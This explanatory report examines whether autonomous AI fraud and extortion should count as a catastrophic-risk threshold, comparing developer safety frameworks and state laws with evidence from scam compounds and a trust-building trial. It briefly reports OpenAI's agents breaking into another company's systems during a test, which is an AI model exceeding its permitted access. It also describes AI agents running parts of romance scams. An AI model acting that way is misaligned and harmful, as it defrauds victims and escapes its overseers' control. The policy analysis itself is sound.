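# Autonomous Fraud and Extortion as a Catastrophic-Risk Threshold for AI Models

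## What is an end-to-end autonomy threshold?

An end-to-end autonomy threshold is a level of ability, written down in advance, at which an AI model can carry out every stage of an operation with little or no human help. The companies that build the most capable models use such thresholds mainly for cyberattacks. Each company has promised to respond when a model reaches one by adding safeguards, restricting who may use the model, or in some cases stopping work on it until the safeguards exist.

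Fraud, scams and extortion have stages too, from choosing a victim to collecting the money. Criminals could in principle hand those stages to AI agents, which are models that use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. Whether developers should treat this like an autonomous cyberattack depends partly on the crimes themselves and partly on how the existing thresholds work.

### Safety frameworks and usage policies

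A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests its models for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of ability (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research) and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. Both are only for what it calls severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The catastrophic tier of a framework or law is the part that deals with harm on this scale, and where a finding can hold back development or release.

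If a model reaches High, OpenAI has committed not to release it without safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI has committed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet that standard. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these commitments. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the leadership.

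Such commitments can still delay a developer's work. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test, and early evidence suggested that an unreleased model might reach Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI cited both developments in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) when it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models. It also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It's hard to say how much of this delay the threshold alone would have caused, since the break-in gave the company a separate reason to stop.

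A usage policy, by contrast, sets rules on what customers may do with a model. Developers enforce it by training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring use and closing accounts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, lists account enforcement as a mitigation. OpenAI seems to treat fraud mainly as a usage-policy matter. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists requests to commit fraud alongside requests for help with violent attacks, among the things the new model handles more safely than the previous one. They don't appear under the cyber threshold, which is the first item in the same list.

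Developers also assess a capability threshold by testing what a model could do, often with its refusals removed, before outsiders can misuse it, whereas for a usage policy they look at what customers ask for and do. If a customer breaks the policy, the developer can close the account, but the policy doesn't commit it to delaying or withdrawing the model.

### One attack, told twice

Uplift is the improvement a model gives to a person who does the work. In an early version of its framework, Meta (2025) described measuring uplift by comparing how well people do a task with the model and how well a control group does it with textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. Autonomy means that the model does the work itself. OpenAI lists "long-range autonomy" as an area for further study, and describes it as carrying out a sequence of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack "without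 being directed by a human".

Suppose a criminal wants to break into a manufacturer's network, copy its designs and demand money for them. If a model gives him uplift, he still runs the attack himself, and it stops when he stops working. He picks the target, decides what to try next, and asks the model to explain an error, summarise a technical manual or tidy the English of his demand. The model might cut a month's work to a week, or let a mediocre intruder perform like a good one.

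With autonomy, the criminal types in a goal. Without further help from him, the model gets into the network, finds the designs, obtains any access it lacks, copies the files and sends the demand, choosing each step based on the result of the last. The manufacturer may lose just as much in either case, but the autonomous attack takes almost none of the criminal's own time and skill.

Many real cases will fall between these, with a person approving a few decisions, and people could disagree about whether that counts as "little or no human help."

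### The wording of the cyber thresholds

OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity applies to a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A bottleneck is the stage that currently limits how much people can do. OpenAI says a model could remove one either by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" (reasonably well-defended ones) or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

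The Critical level also has two routes, and a model needs only one of them:

- With no person stepping in, it can discover flaws ranging from minor to grave in many well-defended critical systems that are in actual use, and turn them into working zero-day exploits. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.
- It can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person has supplied nothing except a high-level goal.

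Nearly all of this wording concerns autonomy. Critical differs from High in the difficulty of the targets, the novelty of the attack and how little a person has to specify. In September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level. It announced that only a small group of testers would at first have access to the model for advanced cybersecurity work, with a wider programme for defenders to follow. OpenAI acknowledged in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the restriction also stops some agencies and businesses from fixing their own weaknesses.

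These levels date from April 2025 and may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by the end of November 2026. It was still using the old scale earlier that month, when, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, it rated another model, GPT-6 Cyber, Critical and released it to a small group of vetted customers.

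Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), these are levels at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google describes its cyber domain as the risk of models "assisting in the development, preparation, and/or execution of a cyber attack", which covers both models that help an attacker and models that attack autonomously. Google accounts for autonomy when it assesses a model, by evaluating abilities that include agency and tool use and by trying to equip the model with the kind of supporting software that others would build around it.

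The consequences also differ from OpenAI's. Google can keep training a model that reaches its critical level for cyber as long as it considers the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy) secure enough. Before releasing the model to the public, Google reviews a safety case, a detailed argument that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level (Flynn, King and Dragan, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025). In April 2026 Google added lower thresholds for less extreme risks, called tracked capability levels, but it has not set one for cyber.

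Meta's definition of its Cyber 1 outcome no longer requires autonomy. In February 2025, Meta defined Cyber 1 as "Automated end-to-end compromise" of a corporate-scale network protected by best practice, such as one with every patch installed. Its current *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines Cyber 1 as a model that "substantially lowers the barrier or reduces cost to a cyberattack" causing large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. A model could meet that definition purely by helping people. The framework still lists full automation as an example of an ability that would lead to Cyber 1, and Meta still tests for it. A model counts as high risk if, for example, it completes at least one realistic attack on a simulated corporate network from start to finish, within ten attempts and without setting off an alert. Meta also tests whether a model can automate any single step that now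 holds attackers back, even if people do the rest.

In the same revision, Meta softened its response to a model reaching the critical level. In 2025 it had committed to stop developing such a model if it could not reduce the risk. It now commits to continue only if risks are "within acceptable levels", which leaves much to the company's discretion.

### Why autonomy became a trigger

OpenAI says it worries that automation could increase the volume of existing attacks and upset the balance between attackers and defenders. Its wording of the High level doesn't specify which bottlenecks a model might remove, but skilled labour is the obvious one. Suppose a gang has five competent intruders who each need two weeks per company, so it can attack 130 companies a year. A model that halves the time raises this to 260, but to reach 2,600 the gang would still have to find and pay fifty intruders, any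 of whom might get caught or talk. If the model can do the whole job, each further attack takes computing time but no new recruits. Something else, perhaps moving the money, will then limit the gang instead of the supply of experts.

Persistence also matters, because few people will keep repeating a failed attempt for a week. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI linked models' growing ability to work alone for long periods to brute-force attacks, which rely on repeated attempts.

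But the arithmetic also shows a weakness in using autonomy as the trigger. If a model made each intruder ten times as fast, the same five people could attack 1,300 companies a year, with a human in charge of every attack. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, makes this objection to the High level: models may "massively boost humans" before they automate anything, and that alone would be frightening. Meta's newer wording handles this problem better but is somewhat less clear, because "substantially" is harder to test than whether a model finished the job.

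### How fraud differs from a cyberattack

**The target of a fraud is a person.** A tester can build a corporate network, install standard defences, have a model attack it and then reset everything for another run. People have no standard defences and can't be reset. A message that one person deletes will persuade another, or the same person in a worse month, and a scam may take weeks to reach the request for money. A developer also can't defraud members of the public to test its model. The distinction from cyberattacks isn't perfectly clean, since many of them begin by deceiving an employee, but that deception is a way into a machine rather than the whole crime.

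For fraud, a finding that a model can complete every stage is of little use unless testers also report how often it succeeds and at what cost. Meta calls a model high risk if it breaks into a network at least once in ten attempts, which is reasonable because a single intrusion into the right network can do enormous damage. A scam, however, can fail nearly every time and still make money, as long as the average return per approach is greater than the cost of making it. Suppose, with invented figures, that one approach in a thousand yields $2,000, for an average of $2 per approach. A human worker who costs $5 per approach loses money at that rate, while an agent that costs ten cents earns $1.90. So an agent could be much less persuasive than a human fraudster and still profit from a campaign that would lose money with human workers.

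Losses from fraud accumulate one household or firm at a time, so the harm is large only in aggregate. By contrast, OpenAI's concern at the Critical level is a lone attacker breaking into military or industrial systems, where the harm could be sudden. Gradual losses fit poorly with the criteria developers use for catastrophic tiers. OpenAI and Meta both look for harms that are immediate or can't feasibly be remedied, and Meta leaves some harms that "unfold gradually" to its other safety processes. Even so, Meta lists scaled fraud among its catastrophic outcomes, and California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, covers some autonomous theft and extortion.

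Three crimes involve different mixes of these problems. In a romance-baiting scam, often called pig butchering, the fraudster builds a relationship with the victim over weeks and then draws them into a fake investment. The scam depends entirely on persuasion, and the total proceeds come from many victims.

Data extortion means stealing an organisation's data and demanding payment not to publish it, whether or not the thief also encrypts the organisation's systems. Meta already counts holding a company to ransom among the possible goals of a Cyber 1 attack, but data extortion also involves negotiating with people after the cyberattack.

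In a fraudulent remote-worker scheme, someone gets remote jobs under false identities to collect the salaries and sometimes to steal data. They have to deceive a recruiter and then keep up the deception for as long as they hold the job, and the employer loses more money with each paycheck.

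## Which safety frameworks and laws already cover autonomous fraud or extortion?

Meta's safety framework lists fraud among its catastrophic outcomes. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that define catastrophic AI risk to include a model stealing or extorting without supervision. Only Meta's framework ties a finding of this risk to a decision about releasing the model. The laws mostly require developers to publish how they manage the risk and to follow what they publish.

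### Meta's Cyber 3

Meta's framework has covered fraud since its first version, under Cyber 3, the last of its three cyber outcomes. In February 2025 Meta described this outcome as "Widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations" through long-form fraud and scams on a large scale. Meta doesn't define "long form", but its example is pig butchering, a scam that can take weeks.

Meta pairs each outcome with a threat scenario, which describes how a model could help cause it. The scenario matters more in practice, because Meta sets a model's risk level based on what the model contributes to the scenario. In April 2026, Meta rewrote both the outcome and the scenario for Cyber 3.

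| Part of Cyber 3 | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Widespread economic damage | Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |
| Conduct | Fraud and scams | Fraud, extortion and scams |
| Examples in the scenario | Pig butchering | Pig butchering, phishing, baiting, impersonation |
| What the model automates | The scam from end to end, including grooming, evading controls, working across platforms and moving money | Any one or more of those stages, or choosing victims, messaging them, or generating content and personas |
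| Cost comparison | The price of black-market services | The money or time the scam would take without frontier AI |
| Example abilities | Planning and carrying out long tasks with web tools | Running chains of financial accounts; running tens of thousands of online accounts |

The 2025 scenario required a model to automate the whole scam. The 2026 scenario requires "significantly scaled" scams and joins the stages with "and/or", so automating a single stage could be enough if it lets the scam grow. A gang whose model finds victims and writes to them for weeks, while its staff open the accounts and move the money, fits only the 2026 scenario.

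As with Cyber 1, Meta now covers models that help people as well as models that replace them, but it dropped a fairly clear test to do so. It doesn't specify how much growth counts as significant.

Meta's two example abilities keep part of the autonomy condition, since both specify "minimal human intervention". In one, a model moves and launders money through many accounts at once, adapting to banks' anti-laundering controls. In the other, it creates and manages huge numbers of realistic social media and financial accounts. These are only examples, so a model could meet the scenario without either. Both concern the logistics of a scam rather than its persuasion, so Meta seems to think that managing accounts and moving money limit scammers at least as much as the difficulty of persuading victims.

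Meta's new outcome includes extortion, but its new scenario does not. The scenario's methods are pig butchering, phishing, baiting and impersonation, which all work by deceiving the victim, and a blackmailer may not need to deceive anyone. So it's unclear how Meta would rate a model that was very good at threatening people and nothing else. The gap is smaller for companies than for individuals, because Cyber 1 already covers an attacker who breaks into a network and holds the owner to ransom. An individual might be threatened over private photographs that weren't stolen from a corporate network.

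Meta now uses the same phrase about casualties in all three cyber outcomes, so it probably standardised the wording rather than concluding that scams cause deaths. The new wording omits "widespread", the only word in the 2025 text that indicated losses spread over many victims. Neither version specifies an amount of loss.

The new cost comparison uses a world without frontier AI as its baseline, while the 2025 wording used the black market, where prices should fall as criminals adopt AI models. Suppose, with invented figures, that targeting a batch of potential victims cost $1,000 before AI, and that services built on older models now do it for $100. A new model that does it for $80 would look almost harmless under the 2025 wording because it is only 20% cheaper than those services, but it is 92% cheaper than the pre-AI price. The new baseline is harder to measure, because investigators can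 look up what criminals charge each other but can no longer observe a world without frontier AI.

### From "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute"

Meta also changed how much a model has to contribute. In 2025, a model reached the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario, which Meta said meant that the scenario wouldn't happen without that particular model. This condition is very hard to meet, because if two companies released equally capable models, a criminal could use either, and each company could argue that its own model wasn't unique.

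Meta's main standard is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor in the outcome. A model is high risk if its release could contribute in this way. It is critical if it poses that risk while Meta is still developing it, or if it meets the old standard of uniquely enabling a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate that risk for the planned release.

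The change is smaller than it sounds for the high risk rating, because the 2025 framework already gave that rating to a model that provided "significant uplift" towards a scenario, even if it didn't enable one. For fraud, the looser scenario probably matters more than the looser verb. Under the 2025 framework, the model that writes to victims for the gang in the earlier example might have counted as uplift towards a fully automated scam if Meta's reviewers chose to see it that way, whereas it fits the 2026 scenario directly.

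Meta also changed its label for the high risk level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so it can now release a high-risk model once it has shown that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. This may make little practical difference, because in 2025 Meta already planned to reduce the risk of such models to moderate and allowed itself to release moderate-risk models.

The critical level is harder to interpret because Meta describes it in two ways. Its summary of the levels requires risks to be "within acceptable levels", but its fuller explanation is stricter and permits development only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. If the fuller explanation governs, Meta has kept more of its original promise to stop than the summary suggests.

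A bigger limitation is that Meta hasn't published a threshold for Cyber 3. For break-ins, it specifies how many attempts a model gets and what the model must achieve. For fraud, it plans to study current scams with internal and external experts, identify the largest bottlenecks that AI could remove, and then write a test and a threshold for each. That order is sensible, but it means Meta has so far committed to working out a threshold, and outsiders can't tell from the framework whether a given model is close to it.

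Meta doesn't explain why it included fraud, beyond the general criteria that every outcome has to meet. Its ownership of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, where scammers can find many victims, may be relevant. Meta has committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year, so the next review is due by April 2027.

### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). In the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), one long sentence defines catastrophic risk. For fraud or extortion to fall under it, all of these conditions must hold:

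- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- It comes from a developer building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, which is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train.
- That activity would "materially contribute" to the harm.
- A single incident kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or causes property losses or damage of over $1 billion.
- The model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
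- What the model does is a cyberattack, or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.

The definition covers theft, "including theft by false pretense", but doesn't use the word "fraud". Theft by false pretense roughly means getting someone's property by lying to them. A fake investment fits this well, but a fraudulent remote-worker scheme fits less neatly because the employer may have received real work for the wages. Lawyers could argue about how much of the salary was stolen.

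The comparison to what a human would have done is probably there because theft and extortion depend on intent. This wording lets a court examine what the model did without first deciding whether a model can have intent.

SB 53's definition requires autonomy for theft and extortion but not for weapons. A model that gives a person "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon meets the definition, but one that gives the same level of help with a scam does not. A gang that uses a model to write to victims, while a hundred staff check the messages and close the deals, therefore falls outside the definition however much it steals. The definition does cover a lone AI agent that extorts people by threats, provided that the harm is large enough. Meta's current scenario covers the gang but may miss the lone agent.

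California doesn't define "meaningful" oversight or specify whose oversight counts. A criminal who sets a goal and returns a month later for the money probably provides none, but one who approves every large transfer might provide enough to take the scheme outside the definition. That would be odd, because the victims lose the same amount either way.

The law also contains several exclusions:

- **Public information.** A risk doesn't count if it comes from information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This shouldn't exclude much autonomous fraud, because an agent does its damage by acting on information as well as supplying it.
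- **Other software.** Harm that a model causes in combination with other software doesn't count if the model made no material contribution. This mostly repeats the main definition. Still, a scam also relies on messaging services, websites and payment systems, so a developer might argue that its model was a minor part of the machinery.
- **Share prices.** A fall in the value of equity isn't a loss of property. If an extortionist published a company's secrets and its shares then collapsed, the collapse wouldn't count towards the total, although a ransom presumably would.
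- **Federal activity.** The law excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which has little bearing on fraud.

### What SB 53 makes a developer do

The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. Each must write, publish and follow a catastrophic-risk framework that describes how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it reviews all of this before deploying a model. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of risks from its internal use of its models.

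None of these duties requires a developer to hold back a model that could commit fraud. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the bill's approach as "very light-touch" in its analysis, *SB 53* (2025). According to the committee, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks, and the bill sets no particular standards for what they disclose. Legislators had also narrowed the bill in response to opposition, including by removing a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

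Under California's SB 53, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If Meta relies on its published framework to satisfy the law, for instance, the state's Attorney General could in principle sue it for releasing a high-risk Cyber 3 model without the promised safeguards. This gives developers an incentive to write a vague fraud threshold, or none, because a firm one creates a duty that the state can enforce.

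It's unclear whether a developer could satisfy the law without addressing theft and extortion. The framework must explain how the developer identifies capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the definition of catastrophic risk includes both crimes. But the law doesn't require a separate threshold for each kind of conduct. A developer could also argue that a billion-dollar autonomous theft isn't yet a foreseeable risk of its models, though this argument gets weaker as the models improve.

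Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The kind of incident relevant to fraud is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, so an autonomous scam that stole far less than $1 billion would probably not qualify. The state may therefore receive no reports under this law of small autonomous frauds, which would be the most useful early evidence that a large one was becoming possible.

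The law also protects employees who assess catastrophic risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. The definition of catastrophic risk is a little wider for these protections because it covers any foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model) from a frontier developer, including models below the computing threshold.

The legislators don't explain why they included theft and extortion in the definition of catastrophic risk. The law's findings list AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples of their concerns, but not fraud. The law also doesn't require a regular review of this choice. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers, but not to the definition of catastrophic risk.

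### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have adopted California's clause on theft and extortion. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats it word for word, including its autonomy condition and severity threshold. New York's governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a legal alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

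The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the two states' framework requirements identical in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, but the wording differs slightly. California requires developers to describe how they "approach" each topic, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle it. A developer with nothing specific to offer on theft might find New York's version harder to satisfy.

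New York also differs in who enforces the law and how quickly developers must report. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the act, and developers must report a critical safety incident to it within 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. From 2028 the office will publish a yearly report with any recommended changes to the act. Unlike California's review, these recommendations could include changing the definition of catastrophic risk.

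The act gives fraud victims no right to sue a developer for violating it. It also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, and in fraud cases the developer will nearly always be able to blame a criminal.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same clause. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the definition as "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. The law firm's paraphrase lists fraud as well as theft, which is slightly broader than the act's wording. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to publish a framework begins a year later.

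From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with its rules on frameworks, a kind of audit that California dropped. The state bars any financial interest between the auditor and the developer, and requires the developer to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. One of the rules is that a developer must follow its own framework, so an auditor could find that a company had ignored a promise about fraud. It's less clear that an auditor could object if the company had never made such a promise.

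Illinois developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours. The Illinois act's maximum penalties are the same as New York's, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

Fraud isn't one of the three categories OpenAI tracks in its *Preparedness Framework*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI treats a capability as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Fraud would have to meet all five criteria to be added.

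Data extortion could still trigger the cyber threshold, because it usually starts with a break-in. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists advances in agentic coding and cybersecurity among the early evidence that Astra might reach Critical. A competent autonomous extortionist would need much the same skills to get into a network. But this kind of cyber finding wouldn't show how well the model can pressure a victim into paying, and it would miss romance-baiting scams entirely, because they don't require a break-in.

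OpenAI has a second document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI designates it as its framework under SB 53, covering catastrophic risks as California defines them, so theft and extortion are included by reference. The document names cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control as key risk categories. Theft and extortion aren't on that list, but OpenAI introduces it with "including" and so doesn't present the list as complete.

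"Harmful manipulation" is the closest category to scams, since a scammer manipulates the victim into paying. But it could be a poor substitute for a fraud category, because a test of manipulation alone would understate the risk from scams that are only moderately persuasive but cheap to run.

### Frameworks and laws compared

The table below compares how Meta, OpenAI and the three states treat fraud and extortion. It doesn't show how Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon or the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats them. Any of these companies that meets California's computing and revenue conditions has the same duties under SB 53, whatever its own framework covers.

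| Instrument | Conduct covered | Autonomy condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, framework of February 2025 | Long-form fraud and scams | The model automates the scam from end to end | High: no release until safeguards lower the risk to moderate. Critical: development stops if Meta can't reduce the risk |
| Meta, framework of April 2026 | Fraud, extortion and scams, though the scenario describes only scams | Automation of one or more stages can be enough | High: release only with safeguards that lower the risk to moderate. Critical: development continues only if the risk is acceptable |
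| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | No fraud category; extortion at most through its cyber threshold | End-to-end automation is one route to High in cyber | For cyber only. High: safeguards before release. Critical: development halts until OpenAI has specified safeguards |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Theft and extortion by reference to California's definition; neither is among the key categories named | As in SB 53 | Serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, so California can penalise OpenAI for not following it |
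| State of California, SB 53 | Extortion and theft, including theft by false pretense | No meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision | Published framework and assessment summaries; incident reports within 15 days; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York State Senate, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Similar publication duties; reports within 72 hours; up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
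| Illinois General Assembly, SB 315, from January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Reports within 72 hours; published framework and yearly independent audit from January 2028; same maximum penalties as New York, according to Carahsoft |

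## How much of a romance or investment scam can AI agents run?

AI agents can already handle much of the conversation in a romance-baiting scam, and in one small trial participants trusted an agent more than briefly trained human partners. In the operations that researchers and companies have described, people still collect the large payments and move the money. Meta's 2026 scenario doesn't require full automation, so it matters which stages limit scammers.

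### Who does the work in a scam centre

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, give an unusually detailed account of the labour behind these scams. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed five victims and 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. The insiders were 115 low-level workers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 people in other roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist.

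They divide the scam into three phases, which they call Hook, Line and Sinker. In Hook, workers contact large numbers of strangers and drop those who seem poor or sceptical. In Line, the workers build trust over weeks or months. In Sinker, the victim puts money into a fake investment platform and keeps adding more until they run out of money or give up. The table splits these phases further because accounts and money movement pose separate problems.

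| Stage | The work | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Contacting strangers and screening them for wealth and receptiveness | Low-level workers, sometimes with bots that send greetings |
| Making and keeping accounts | Registering profiles under bought identities and replacing them when needed | Low-level workers, and probably outside suppliers |
| Building trust | Writing to the victim daily as an invented person, with an occasional video call | Low-level workers following a playbook |
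| Presenting the false investment | Hinting at financial success, then signing the victim up to a fake platform | Low-level workers at first, then senior specialists |
| Taking payment | Showing false gains, allowing small withdrawals and pressing for larger deposits | Senior specialists |
| Moving the money | Laundering the proceeds through chains of transactions | Upper management and launderers |

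In one Myanmar division with about 300 staff, 87% worked on Hook and Line. The other 13% handled Sinker, strategy, laundering and the technical systems. Handing victims from one group to the other seems to be normal practice, since 127 of the 145 insiders described it.

The 87% figure is the share of workers in a single division who hold conversations. It doesn't measure how hard or essential each job is, so it doesn't show that AI could take over 87% of the crime. In a division of 300, about 261 people hold conversations and 39 do everything else. If agents replaced all 261, the division could defraud the same number of victims with less than a seventh of its staff. To defraud ten times as many, it would probably need more specialists and launderers, unless the 39 have a lot of spare time. Some of them might, because part of their job is managing the 261 people the agents would replace.

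### AI as a drafting and translation tool

From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues also asked insiders about AI, and all 34 people interviewed in this period reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers commonly used it to polish their drafts, translate messages and draft replies from the chat history, copying the text back and forth by hand. Face-swapping software for short video calls was also routine, which the study defines as reported in at least 75% of interviews. A person still sat in front of the camera during these calls.

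Most of this is uplift, because the worker runs the conversation and the model improves the writing. Uplift is harder to distinguish from autonomous fraud when a worker pastes in the victim's messages and sends back whatever the model writes, because the worker then contributes very little beyond the pasting.

OpenAI's threat reports describe much the same pattern over 18 months. In February 2025, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described a network in Cambodia that used OpenAI's models to translate and write comments for romance-baiting scams. *Scam operations* (2025) reports that by October the company had banned accounts linked to networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, which used AI for scripts, impersonation, translation and engaging victims. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), which accompanied those bans, reports that criminals and other banned actors were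 repeatedly adding AI to their existing workflows rather than building new ones around it.

In the most recent case, from July 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably based around the Cambodian city of Poipet, that ran romance, investment, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time. Its workers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages, forge documents and create a picture of a cryptocurrency trading screen. They also used it for office work, including records of employees' debts and fines. The network may have dealt with hundreds of targets. Its workers mentioned victims losing thousands of dollars each, but OpenAI couldn't verify those losses.

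Models improved a great deal between the first of these reports and the last, but the documented uses changed much less. Scam centres may have enough workers and not need models to do more. Or OpenAI may mostly catch people who describe their business to ChatGPT, like the users in an earlier case who asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". A group running a freely downloadable model on its own computers would be much harder for OpenAI to detect.

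### Systems that converse unaided

Fewer than 35% of the 34 insiders described pilots of real automation. The pilots included greetings written by a model and tests in which one worker used a model to answer several victims at once. One insider described bots that sent greetings until a target replied, and then a person took over. Gressel and colleagues received no reports of a system that ran the whole trust-building phase, let alone the whole scam.

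OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a more automated operation, which OpenAI named "Date Bait". A network very likely based in Cambodia used a fake dating agency to target young men in Indonesia. Paid advertisements led them to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, asked what kind of relationship they wanted and sent them to Telegram. There, human operators using ChatGPT worked alongside an automated system. A "mentor" then took over, using ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed each target to make a series of growing payments.

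An AI system held the first conversation by itself and shared the second with people, while staff using AI pressured victims to pay. The network had separate teams for finding leads, receiving them and supervising the work, much like the compounds in the interviews. OpenAI estimates that the network probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month, but the estimate relies mainly on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and they may have exaggerated.

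OpenAI thinks targeted advertising was a key reason people responded to Date Bait, so the AI-written text may not have been what made it work. OpenAI found a similar pattern in influence operations, where posts from the same AI-generated batch got anywhere from almost no views to tens of thousands. If OpenAI is right, finding targets depends at least as much on access to an audience as on good writing.

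Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) also describes scammers using AI to produce believable conversations over several messages before they attempt the scam. The report doesn't specify whether a person approves each message, so the AI could be drafting messages for a scammer or carrying on the conversation by itself.

Scam centres could presumably automate more of these conversations than they do. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that the main barrier was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for API access to a model. If model prices fall, or police raids make compounds more expensive to run, automation could become the cheaper option even if models don't improve.

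### The seven-day trial

Gressel and colleagues ran a blinded trial of the Line phase to test whether an agent could build trust without a worker in between. They recruited 36 volunteers from a university community and its networks. Four took part in a pilot, ten of the remaining 32 withdrew, and 22 people from 12 countries finished.

Each participant chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. Participants believed both partners were human, but one was an agent built from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with added software for memory and realistic timing. The human partners came from the same university as the lead author and had six hours of training. Both partners followed an agenda adapted from scam playbooks but kept the relationship platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

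| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall trust | Higher for the agent (p = 0.007) |
| Emotional trust | Higher for the agent (p = 0.004) |
| Feeling of connection | Higher for the agent (p = 0.020) |
| Reliability | Leaned towards the agent (p = 0.076) |
| Trust in online conversation | Leaned towards the agent (p = 0.085) |
| Installed the partner's app | 46% for the agent, 18% for the human |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if participants trusted both partners equally. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05, and by that standard the advantage in emotional trust is fairly convincing. Participants also sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the agent, and one called its company "almost addictive".

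The app result is much weaker than it looks. Of the 22 participants, about ten (46%) installed the agent's app and four (18%) installed the human's, and the study gives no significance test for the difference. Each participant received both requests, so the significance depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the agent's, an exact test gives p of about 0.03. If just one of the four did not, p rises to about 0.07. The requests also differed, since the human recommended a puzzle app and the agent a productivity app, each with its own pretext.

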